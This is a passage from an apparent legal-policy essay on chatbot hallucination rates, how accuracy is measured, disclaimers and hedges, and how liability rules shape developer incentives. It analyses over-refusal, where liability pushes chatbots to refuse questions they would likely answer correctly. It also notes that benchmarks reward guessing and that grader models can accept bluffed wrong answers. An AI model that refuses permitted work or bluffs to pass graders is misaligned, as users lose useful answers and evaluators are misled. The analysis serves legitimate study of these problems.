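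The first stage of training pushes a model to match the frequencies in real text. If 20% of new posts describe unfamiliar lunches, a model that matches this frequency will also describe them about 20% of the time. Nearly all of these lunches will be invented, because plausible lunches vastly outnumber real ones, so the model's hallucination rate on lunches will be close to 20%. The exact bound subtracts a few corrections, including 0.7 percentage points for chance when there are a million posts. The bound also falls as the model becomes more miscalibrated, which here means that its probabilities for statements don't match how often they occur in real text.

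Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get some other kinds of facts wrong, such as the titles of published articles, which usually appear in many places, or arithmetic, which follows rules. Court decisions are like titles in this respect. Yet Restrepo and colleagues recount that lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Errors like these must have other causes, such as a model too small to store every title, and better design may remove them. But a local electrician's criminal record, or lack of one, is the kind of fact that appears once or never.

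### Writing true statements and recognising them

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to all kinds of errors by comparing producing true statements with recognising them. They proved that a model that is bad at recognising true statements must also produce false ones.

To use a model as a judge, they look at the probability it gives to a statement and treat the statement as accepted if that probability is above a threshold. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements. They then imagine testing the judge on a mixture of true statements and randomly chosen false ones, half of each. The bound is

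share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share misjudged − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration.

For example, suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 800 people out of 1,000 and gives all 365 dates the same probability for the other 200. The test consists of 1,000 correct dates and 1,000 wrong ones. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so the threshold is 1/364. For the 200 unknown people, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects the correct date along with the wrong ones. It misjudges 200 of the 2,000 statements, or 10%.

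Doubling this gives 20%. There is one true date for every 364 false ones, so the next term subtracts 0.3 percentage points, and the miscalibration in this example is zero. At least 19.7% of the model's answers must therefore be false. The model guesses 200 birthdays and gets about one in 365 right, so by direct count about 19.9% of its answers are false, which is consistent with this minimum.

Both proofs assume that the training text contains no errors. This makes their results stronger, because real text contains many errors and models repeat some of them. Other assumptions make the results less useful for predicting how often a product will be wrong. Kalai and Vempala consider a model that writes without a prompt, and assume that each training document contains at most one fact. Both papers describe models after the first stage of training, before developers tune them to answer questions.

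The earlier proof also defines truth in an unusual way. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a "fact" is anything that the source documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a genuine discovery. By the same definition, repeating a libel from a source document would not be a hallucination. A court has to ask whether the statement is true, so it can't simply adopt the mathematicians' count of hallucinations.

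### The price of never being wrong

Kalai and colleagues reject the popular conclusion that hallucinations are inevitable. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. This program would lack the calibration that the first stage of training produces, so it doesn't contradict the proof.

The pharmacy chain could similarly have its chatbot identify the drug and display the dosage section of the official leaflet word for word. The chatbot might still pick the wrong leaflet, but it could not invent a dose. However, it could not help a customer whose question the leaflet doesn't answer.

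Abstaining loses very few correct answers when the model is only guessing. If the model in the birthday example abstained on the 200 people it knew nothing about, it would avoid about 199 false answers and usually lose at most one correct answer. Abstaining loses many more correct answers on questions the model usually gets right. If it answers 100 questions with 90% accuracy, abstaining on all of them prevents 10 false answers but also withholds 90 correct ones.

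Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A legislature could therefore reasonably forbid a pharmacy's chatbot to invent doses. But if it forbade a general-purpose chatbot to state any falsehood, the only legally safe product would be one that refused most of what people ask.

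### What search and source-checking leave

Unsupported statements are easier to eliminate when a model works from a document than when it works from memory. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model working from a document should add facts that the document doesn't contain, because software can compare the answer with the document and discard anything unsupported. In *Mata*, a program could have looked up all six opinions in a legal database and found that none existed.

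Checking whether a real source supports a claim is harder than checking whether the source exists. Restrepo and colleagues mention *Coomer v. Lindell*, in which a judge found nearly thirty defective citations in one brief. Some of the cases were invented, but the brief also misquoted decisions and attributed the wrong rulings to them. To catch a wrongly described ruling, a program has to interpret the decision, and that program is usually another language model, which makes its own errors. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a study commissioned by The New York Times in early 2026, which found that Google's AI Overviews frequently gave unsupported answers.

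An answer can also match its source and still be false. On 20 October 2026, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data. Major poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had already picked up its numbers. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reported that the fake pollster had appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 races in the US midterm elections. A program that compared those answers with the published polls would have marked them as accurate.

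The source may also be correct but apply to a different place or year. States United points out that US voting rules differ between states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and change with every election cycle. A chatbot that accurately reports last year's deadline, or a neighbouring state's, can cause a voter to miss their own.

### How often leading models are wrong

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that models may decline to answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% in results updated on 7 November 2026, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

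When Artificial Analysis introduced the test in 2025, it calculated this rate using only the questions that a model had failed to answer correctly. The rate was the share of those questions that received a wrong answer instead of an abstention. If the updated test still works this way, a model that answered 500 out of 1,000 questions correctly and had a rate of 4.2% would have given 21 wrong answers and abstained 479 times. It would have given a false answer to 2.1% of all the questions, not 4.2%.

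The first results, in November 2025, were far worse. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, at just over half, but its hallucination rate was about 88%, because when it couldn't answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the revision alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The newer result is good evidence that developers can make a model abstain on most questions it would get wrong while it still answers a large share of all questions correctly.

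The most accurate model can still make more false statements than a less accurate one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on the updated test and GPT-6.2 Astra second, but that ranking alone doesn't show how often either model guessed wrong. The table compares three invented models given the same 1,000 questions.

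| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 600 | 950 |
| Wrong answers | 250 | 40 | 40 |
| Abstentions | 50 | 360 | 10 |
| Accuracy (correct, out of all questions) | 70% | 60% | 95% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 25% | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong, out of questions answered | 26% | 6% | 4% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 83% | 10% | 80% |

Model A is more accurate than Model B but makes over six times as many false statements because it rarely abstains. A court that looked only at accuracy would prefer the model that misleads people more often.

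The last row can also mislead. Model C makes exactly as many false statements as Model B and answers 350 more questions correctly, yet its rate in that row is eight times as high. This is because it abstains on only 10 of the 50 questions it can't answer correctly, even though it has few such questions. The last row measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. The share of answered questions that were wrong is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answer.

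Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular language model tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, so an "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer. The tenth used a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" might still score lower than a fairly good answer containing a hallucination.

### Grading a long answer

Most chatbot answers contain several claims, some true and some false, so evaluators often divide an answer into short statements and grade each one. Min and colleagues described an influential version of this method in *FActScore* (2023). Software splits a biography into separate statements and checks each against Wikipedia, and the score is the share that Wikipedia supports.

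Suppose a chatbot tells a homeowner that an electrician has worked in the town since 2009, specialises in rewiring, has good reviews and was convicted of fraud in 2018. If the conviction is the only false claim, the error rate is 25% per claim but 100% per answer. If the chatbot added 16 accurate details about his services, the rate per claim would fall to 5%, but the answer would harm him just as much.

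The gap between the share of claims that are false and the share of answers that contain a false claim grows as answers get longer. If each answer contains 20 claims, and each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, about 33% of answers will contain at least one error. A company could advertise the 2% figure while its critics published the 33% figure, and both would be accurate.

Splitting an answer into separate statements also hides what the answer leaves out. If a jury acquitted a man of fraud, "He was charged with fraud in 2018" may be true but is badly misleading, and a grader who checks each statement on its own will find no error.

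Measuring accuracy also requires knowing the right answers. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an evaluation of chatbots' answers about US elections, separates establishing the truth from classifying the answers. Mistakes in the first step can lower an accurate chatbot's score. For example, if the answer key contains an old registration deadline, the grader will mark the new one wrong. Wikipedia also has no information about most electricians, so a grader relying on it would count a true statement about one as unsupported.

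Evaluators increasingly use language models to grade answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists an "Equality Checker LLM", a language model that compares an answer with the expected one. Kalai and colleagues found that four of the ten tests they examined used language models as graders, and they warn that such graders may occasionally accept a wrong answer given as a bluff.

Human graders also make mistakes. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues built software that checked claims with Google searches. Its ratings matched those of human graders on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged the software correct in 76.

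Grading mistakes matter most when false statements are rare. Suppose a chatbot makes 10,000 claims, of which 200 are false, and an automated grader catches 90% of the false claims but wrongly flags 3% of the true ones. It would flag 180 false claims and 294 true ones, so the measured error rate would be 4.7% when the real rate is 2%. An auditor can correct the figure by having specialists review the flagged claims and a random sample of the rest. A court should therefore ask whether anyone did this before it accepts a low error rate from an automated grader.

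### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

General tests usually have short questions with fixed answers. Several groups instead tested chatbots on practical questions before the November 2026 US elections. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe the largest of these tests in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Researchers working for the nonprofit collected 151,872 answers from seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. They took their questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions about 63 close races.

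Earlier in the year, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports much higher failure rates for the election questions in that test. The table shows what each figure counted.

| Test and questions | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
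| Seven services, all questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Seven services, all questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| Seven services, how to vote | A stated fact that was outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| Seven services, how to vote | Something that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong deadline | 5.9% |
| Forum AI, elections | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
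| Forum AI, elections | Failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The two tests used different questions, services and dates, so the table can't show which group graded more accurately. But even within a single test, the failure rate more than doubles under a broader definition of failure. A newspaper that reported only Forum AI's 90% would suggest to readers that chatbots are nearly always wrong about elections, although almost two thirds of the answers contained no factual error.

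Fewer than half of the flawed answers about how to vote could have made somebody miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. This narrowest category may be the most useful to a court. A regulator concerned with lost votes should concentrate on it, though one concerned with public knowledge would have reason to count the other flawed answers too.

Non-answers also complicate these results. For the same voting questions, 32% of Spanish requests ended in a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of English ones. A service could look accurate in Spanish simply because it often failed to answer.

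The results also varied greatly between services. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer out of three, Copilot in one out of four and ChatGPT in one out of ten. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

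Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. A developer interface lets other businesses send questions directly to a model, often without the consumer chatbot's standing instructions, search tools and filters. A test of that interface alone might therefore be poor evidence of what a voter saw on Claude's website. The nonprofit's check on the website weakens the objection, and a court could settle the matter by having an expert put the same questions to the interface and the website on the same day.

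The developer interface could still be the right thing to test in another case. If the pharmacy chain had built its chatbot on that interface, the developer's consumer safeguards would not have protected the woman. The relevant system would be the pharmacy's chatbot, including the pharmacy's own instructions and filters.

### The hallucination rate that Pieces advertised

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. These two limits are equal, so a hospital would need to know how "critical" differed from "severe". It would also need to know whether the company was counting errors per summary, per sentence or per claim.

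At least four major Texas hospitals used the product. The state's attorney general investigated Pieces and alleged that the rates were "likely inaccurate" and may have violated Texas consumer protection law. They settled in September 2024. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had accurately stated its hallucination rate, which it called the agreement's sole focus. No court decided whether the rate was accurate. The agreement involved no payment and lasts five years, though the state can end it after one year if the company asks.

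To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error, reviewers would have to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries, even if they found no severe errors. At five minutes per summary, that would take 25,000 hours. A company could save time by having software select suspicious summaries for doctors to read, but it would then have to show that the software missed almost none of the severe errors.

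A rate of 1 in 100,000 would also still allow some errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. At the advertised limit, about 54 of them would have contained a severe error.

The settlement shows that ordinary consumer protection law can be applied to misleading error rates without an AI-specific statute. Its weakness is that it lets Pieces explain a figure instead of proving it. A clear definition helps a hospital understand the claim, but only an audit can show whether it is true.

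### What a published error rate can prove

The woman in hospital could use a published error rate to show that the company knew about a danger. If the pharmacy's own tests had found wrong doses in 3% of answers, the pharmacy could hardly call her accident unforeseeable. A general score for factual accuracy would help her much less, because it may include few questions about doses.

A good test result also has limits. Suppose an independent tester put 3,000 randomly chosen dose questions to the chatbot and found no tenfold errors. The tester could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000. If customers asked 500,000 such questions a year, the result would still be consistent with up to about 500 dangerous answers a year. The test would be evidence that the pharmacy had taken care, but it could not show that the woman had misremembered what the chatbot told her. The court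 would need the record of her conversation to establish that.

Comparisons between companies could be especially useful in negligence cases. The radio host in *Walters* offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. If a rival chatbot had made far fewer false statements in the same test while answering about as many questions correctly, that would suggest a safer design was possible. The comparison would be much weaker if the rival simply refused more questions or came out two years later.

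In the electrician's case, an expert could ask both the chatbot that accused him and a version with a filter whether 1,000 tradespeople with clean records had convictions. Suppose the original falsely accused 10 of them, and the filtered version accused only 3 of those 10 and nobody else. The filter would have stopped 70% of the false accusations, so the electrician could argue that it would probably have stopped the one about him.

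All these comparisons depend on testing the right version. Companies update their models and filters often, and Microsoft's improvements to Copilot could make an error rate measured in October out of date by November. Artificial Analysis tests some models at their top effort settings, which customers of a cheaper service may not get. An expert for the electrician should therefore test the system as it was when the homeowner asked, which is possible only if the company has kept that version.

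Counts of incidents don't show how often AI fabricates citations. Voss reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. This is a serious problem for the courts, but it doesn't show that models had become eight times less reliable. Many more lawyers may have been using AI, and judges may have become better at spotting invented cases. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI's help, so nobody can calculate the rate.

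An error rate does not measure how much damage the errors did. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that around one in eight voters sought political information from chatbots at the 2024 general election, but finds little evidence that the chatbots made people less informed. To prove harm to public knowledge, a regulator would therefore need to measure what people believed after reading the answers, as well as how many of the answers were false.

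## Whether users heed disclaimers and expressions of doubt

A warning has no effect if users don't notice it. A warning they do notice can make them trust every answer less, so that they reject good advice along with bad. A rule that excuses hedged errors makes sense only if hedges lead users to doubt or check the wrong answers in particular.

### The journalist and the front-page reader

Eric Goldman's blog quotes the judge in *Walters* as saying that "a reasonable user like Riehl", a journalist who had seen repeated disclaimers, would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it.

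The Munich judges assumed a much more casual reader, the "front-page reader" who sees only the headlines. PPC Land traces this concept to a 1998 decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In LG München I, the judges reasoned that an AI overview makes sense by itself, so people generally have no reason to check it.

Each court may have been right about its own readers, because the courts had different products and facts before them. Riehl had read in ChatGPT's replies that it could not open his link, and he knew that its information ended before the lawsuit began. Google's overview contained no such signals. It was labeled as AI-written, and small symbols led to the sources, but further information about those sources was behind a three-dot menu. The Georgia judge also had only one journalist's understanding of the answer to consider, while the Munich judges had to consider everyone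 who might search for the publishers.

*Walters* is therefore weak support for the idea that a disclaimer is enough by itself. Goldman observes that if it were, lawsuits like this one would be pointless. But Riehl had much more specific reasons for doubt than a disclaimer, including a copy of the real complaint. The law firm Haynes Boone notes that the ruling doesn't settle what happens when a reader believes the output, when many people receive it, or when others repeat it.

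According to Grünecker, the Berlin court that dismissed the perfume company's claim thought people understand AI overviews as summaries of other websites. They may well, but knowing where a summary comes from doesn't tell them whether it is accurate.

### Disclaimers that have disappeared

Users can heed a disclaimer only if the model gives one. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the model said that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

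The only 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average rate fell to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for those from 2024 and just under 1% for those from 2025. Individual models varied widely. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a rate of 57.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%.

Answers about medicines had the fewest disclaimers of the five subjects tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 0.3% of these answers, compared with 80.7% of its answers about mental health. None of the four models from 2025 included any. If the pharmacy chain had built its chatbot on one of those four and added no warning of its own, the woman would probably have seen no disclaimer in the answer about her dose.

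The decline may have been smaller for ordinary users than the researchers measured. They used developer interfaces, so they did not count the notices that consumer chatbots display below the text box. They also did not count advice to consult a pharmacist, which may be more useful than a reminder that the chatbot is an AI. Newer models may behave differently.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, worded to reflect how serious the question is. It makes sense to warn more strongly about an overdose than about a mild rash, because a mistake would do more damage. But a question's seriousness doesn't show how likely the answer is to be wrong. Sharma's study measured only whether disclaimers appeared, so it can't show whether patients would act on them.

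### How wording and length affect trust

People rely less on answers that express doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The task was a simulated trivia game without real model output, so the phrase mattered more than it would in a long answer full of other details.

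A company could reduce reliance this way without helping anyone find the errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

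When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, they had more confidence in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so it contained useful information about their reliability that was missing from their explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

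Across the three models, participants trusted long explanations most, but they told right answers from wrong ones no better than when they saw the briefest answers, which gave only a choice and how sure the model was. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. A company that adds a hedge could therefore cancel out some of its effect by surrounding it with more text.

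The researchers also had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and showed these to participants at random. They then kept only the participants' estimates for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the best evidence here for a calibration standard, although the researchers used existing responses to simulate a system whose wording matches its confidence, instead of giving people one to use.

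Even with matched wording, participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. The woman has an advantage over them because, if the model hedges, she could check the leaflet in the box.

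### Hedges on right and wrong answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source they liked. One group received no AI help. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of the answers were wrong. Every unhedged answer began with "Yes" or "No", much like the overviews in the Munich case.

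One group saw no hedges. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for a third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

First-person hedges reduced how often people agreed with the system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People without AI help had the highest share of correct answers, 74.2%, but that is partly because the system was wrong half the time, so it doesn't show that people are usually better off without a chatbot.

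Kim and colleagues then separated the questions the system answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

| What participants saw | System was right | System was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer (same questions) | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answers in the group without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answer | 92.2% | 43.6% |
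| First-person group, hedged answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answer | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Without hedges, people accepted a wrong answer about two thirds of the time, behaving much more like the Munich court's casual reader than like Riehl. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered the share of participants' answers that were correct by 3 percentage points when the system was right and raised it by about 8 when the system was wrong. The impersonal hedge prevented more mistakes but also made people reject more of the system's correct answers. These comparisons were exploratory, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

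Randomly placed hedges helped more with wrong answers than they hurt with right ones, probably because they led people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. A search tends to confirm a right answer and expose a wrong one. Hedges placed mainly on doubtful answers should work better still, but the experiment did not test this.

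Even when a wrong answer had no hedge, the first-person group did better than the group without hedges, at 43.6% compared with 33.0%. Seeing hedges on some answers may have made people warier of all the system's answers. The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with an average score of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 without hedges.

More than half of the people who saw hedges took them to mean the system had trouble with that question. A few were more cynical, and one thought the system hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". If a company hedged everything to avoid lawsuits, this suspicion could become common, and people would have little reason to take its hedges seriously.

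The experiment has other limits. Participants spent about 20 minutes answering somebody else's medical questions for $5. People may check more carefully when their own health is at stake, or they may stop noticing hedges they see every day. No group received the same advice from a person, so the results can't confirm the Hamm judges' view that people trust machines more than humans.

### How often people check the sources

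Google told the Munich court that users can check its overviews by following the links. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked on a link for about a third of the answers, but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds. The researchers estimated an even wider gap after adjusting for differences between people and questions.

Some participants may have counted reading the titles of the links as checking the answer. One wrote that if a title agreed with the AI's answer, "I assumed it was the right answer." That would have been risky in the Munich case, where the title of the law firm's warning about someone else began with "Beware of" and could easily have looked like confirmation of an accusation of fraud.

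Having an AI answer also made people less likely to look elsewhere. People without AI help reported searching the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged AI answers. This isn't necessarily a problem if the answer is right, but a company can't assume that its users will check as carefully as they would have without the chatbot.

Data from real searches suggest the same thing, though less clearly. PPC Land reports research on 300,000 search terms in which clicks on the top-ranking pages fell by 34.5% when an AI overview appeared. Some users who didn't click had probably found all they needed in the overview. The figure doesn't show whether users were more likely to click when the overview was wrong, which matters most for liability.

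A court could ask the company for any records of how many people opened a source before leaving the page, both for accurate answers and for ones the company later found to be false. If only 5% opened a source in both cases, the company could not credibly argue that its links protected the public.

### What a warning could do for the woman in hospital

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers 1,000 questions about doses and gets 50 wrong. If every answer carries a disclaimer and one customer in five checks the leaflet, whether or not the answer is right, 200 customers check and catch 10 of the errors. If the chatbot instead hedges 100 answers, 40 of which are wrong, and half of the customers who see a hedge check the leaflet, only 50 customers check, but they catch 20 errors.

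With the hedges, customers catch twice as many errors with a quarter of the checking, but 30 still rely on a wrong dose. If the chatbot refused to give a dose in those 100 cases and told customers to read the leaflet, only 10 wrong doses would remain. It would also withhold 60 correct answers, but those customers could find the dose in the leaflet. When a drug dose is in serious doubt, refusing to give it is therefore better than hedging.

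A hedge should therefore not be a complete defence for the pharmacy. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people accepted about 48% of the wrong answers that had a first-person hedge. A pharmacy that expected similar results could not reasonably rely on "I'm not sure" to protect customers who are shown a possible tenfold overdose.

The same figures make it hard for the woman to win a claim based only on a missing hedge. Without hedges, people accepted about 67% of the wrong answers. If a hedge reduced that to 48%, it would have saved only about 28% of those who would otherwise have been misled. She has to show that a hedge would more likely than not have saved her, so she would need other evidence, such as a habit of checking the leaflet when she is unsure. The pharmacy's specific wording, "I could not find this dose in the official leaflet", could also make a difference because, unlike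 the hedges in the experiment, it identifies exactly what to check.

The pharmacy might argue that she was careless to ignore a disclaimer on its website. The evidence that people often accept confident wrong answers counts against this, although common behaviour is not always reasonable. A court could still reduce her compensation because she didn't read the leaflet, particularly if the dose was obviously far too high, but a general disclaimer would add little to the argument for a reduction.

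### Why warnings don't protect the electrician

A warning to the homeowner does not protect the electrician if the homeowner believes the accusation anyway. Unlike Riehl, the homeowner had no document to compare with the answer, and the answer did not contradict itself.

Even a warning that makes users more doubtful may not prevent harm to the person described. Suppose it reduces the homeowner's belief that the electrician was convicted of fraud from 80% to 30%. In an experiment, that would count as a large drop in trust. But few people would give their house keys to someone they think has a 30% chance of being a convicted fraudster when another electrician is available. The homeowner can hire someone else without checking the claim, and the electrician loses the job.

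People may also leave out the warning when they repeat a chatbot's claim. The homeowner might tell a neighbour that the electrician has a conviction without mentioning that this came from a chatbot. The neighbour then hears the accusation from someone they trust and never sees the disclaimer or the hedge.

Correcting the falsehood helps the electrician more than warning about it. By the time of the Munich judgment, Google's overview for the publishers' shop included a sentence telling users not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. That sentence could reach even a front-page reader because it was part of the answer, and it stated the truth instead of just casting doubt. But it appeared only after the publishers had found the accusation and complained. The electrician may never learn what the homeowner read, so he may never ask for a correction.

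## What each standard would lead developers to train for

The electrician is best protected if the chatbot never invents the conviction. The law can change how much a wrong answer costs a developer, and whether it pays to train a model to abstain instead of guessing depends on that cost.

### When it pays to answer

Suppose a chatbot has a probability p of answering a question correctly. A right answer earns the developer b, for instance in subscription fees. A wrong one earns nothing and costs L in damages, and declining to answer earns and costs nothing. Under strict liability, the developer makes an average of pb − (1 − p)L by letting the chatbot answer. This is positive only when

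p > L/(L + b).

L is the average cost of a wrong answer, counting the many that hurt nobody. Suppose a right answer earns 1 cent. If wrong answers about shop opening hours cost a quarter of a cent on average, it pays to answer whenever the chatbot has more than a 20% chance of being right. If wrong answers about drug doses cost $10 on average, it pays to answer only when that chance is above 99.9%.

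Damages therefore work like the penalty for wrong answers in the test-scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. If b = 1 and L = t/(1 − t), then L + b = 1/(1 − t), so L/(L + b) = t.

With no liability, L is zero and even a wild guess pays, unless customers notice the mistakes and leave.

Under negligence, a developer that has taken due care pays nothing for the remaining errors, so it lets its model answer freely. The result depends on whether courts count abstaining as part of due care. If b also measures the value of a right answer to society, the Learned Hand test gives the same threshold as strict liability. Abstaining sacrifices pb and prevents harm of (1 − p)L, so answering is careless when pb is less than (1 − p)L. But unlike under strict liability, the court has to estimate p, which the developer is much better placed to know. If the court looks only for warnings and standard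 industry measures, as in Hangzhou, the developer gains nothing in court by also training its model to abstain.

A calibration rule would lead the developer to train the chatbot to report p, because reporting any other figure raises the expected penalty. The rule doesn't stop the chatbot from answering when p is low, so the woman might still receive the wrong dose, with "60% sure" attached.

If a regulator enforces a public duty of accuracy by sampling answers, the developer has an incentive to lower its model's overall error rate. Unless the regulator weights errors by the harm they do, the developer can meet a 3% error limit by having the model answer more easy questions, without improving its answers about drug doses.

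### Refusing too much and too little

Developers receive only part of the value of a right answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 cents to society but earns the developer 1 cent, and a wrong one does 30 cents of harm. The chatbot should answer when it has more than a 75% chance of being right, since 30/(30 + 10) = 0.75. But a developer that pays for all the harm will set the threshold at 30/31, or about 97%. Its chatbot will refuse questions it has a 75% to 97% chance of getting right, although answering them would do more good than harm. This over-refusal is likely to be worst where users gain much more than they pay, as when someone who can't afford a doctor asks a free chatbot a medical question.

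But most victims never sue. If only one in thirty recovers damages, L falls to 1 cent and the threshold to 50%, so the developer gives many answers that do more harm than good. The two distortions cancel out if the developer pays for the same share of the harm as it receives of the value, which in this example would happen if one victim in ten recovered damages.

Under strict liability, a company would pay for more of the harm it causes in some subjects than in others. A woman injured by a chatbot's wrong dose knows which chatbot gave it and has hospital records to prove her injury, while an electrician who loses a job because of a chatbot's false accusation may never learn why. Strict liability could therefore make a company refuse questions about doses, many of which it would have answered correctly, while it still answers questions about tradesmen's pasts. A legislature could correct for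 this by setting a high fixed sum for each false accusation, so that the company pays the few victims who find out as much in total as it would have owed all of them.

The model also assumes a fixed number of questions. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability affects how much people engage in a risky activity, as well as how carefully they do it. A careful driver who pays only for negligence can ignore the accidents that careful driving still causes when deciding how far to drive, while one who pays for every accident has a reason to drive less. Similarly, under negligence, a search company that has taken due care can put AI summaries above every search for a person's name without counting the remaining harm. Under strict liability, it would have to consider whether each kind of summary is worth that harm.

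When several companies can prevent an error, the choice of defendant matters too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's later work to warn that a party that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention. If only the pharmacy chain has to pay for wrong doses, the developer has little reason to train its model to abstain, unless the chain can require this by contract.

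### Defensive hedging

If a hedge protects a developer from damages, the developer has a reason to hedge almost every answer. Suppose a hedge removes all liability for a wrong answer, L, but makes each right answer slightly less attractive to users, which costs the developer h. Hedging then saves money whenever the probability that the answer is right, p, is below L/(L + h). If L is 30 cents and h is a tenth of a cent, the developer will hedge every answer that it is less than 99.7% sure of.

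If nearly every answer carries a hedge, users learn no more from the hedges than from a general disclaimer. Something similar has happened with California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. A sign costs much less than a lawsuit, so businesses post warnings in places such as car parks and hotels, usually without saying how large the risk is.

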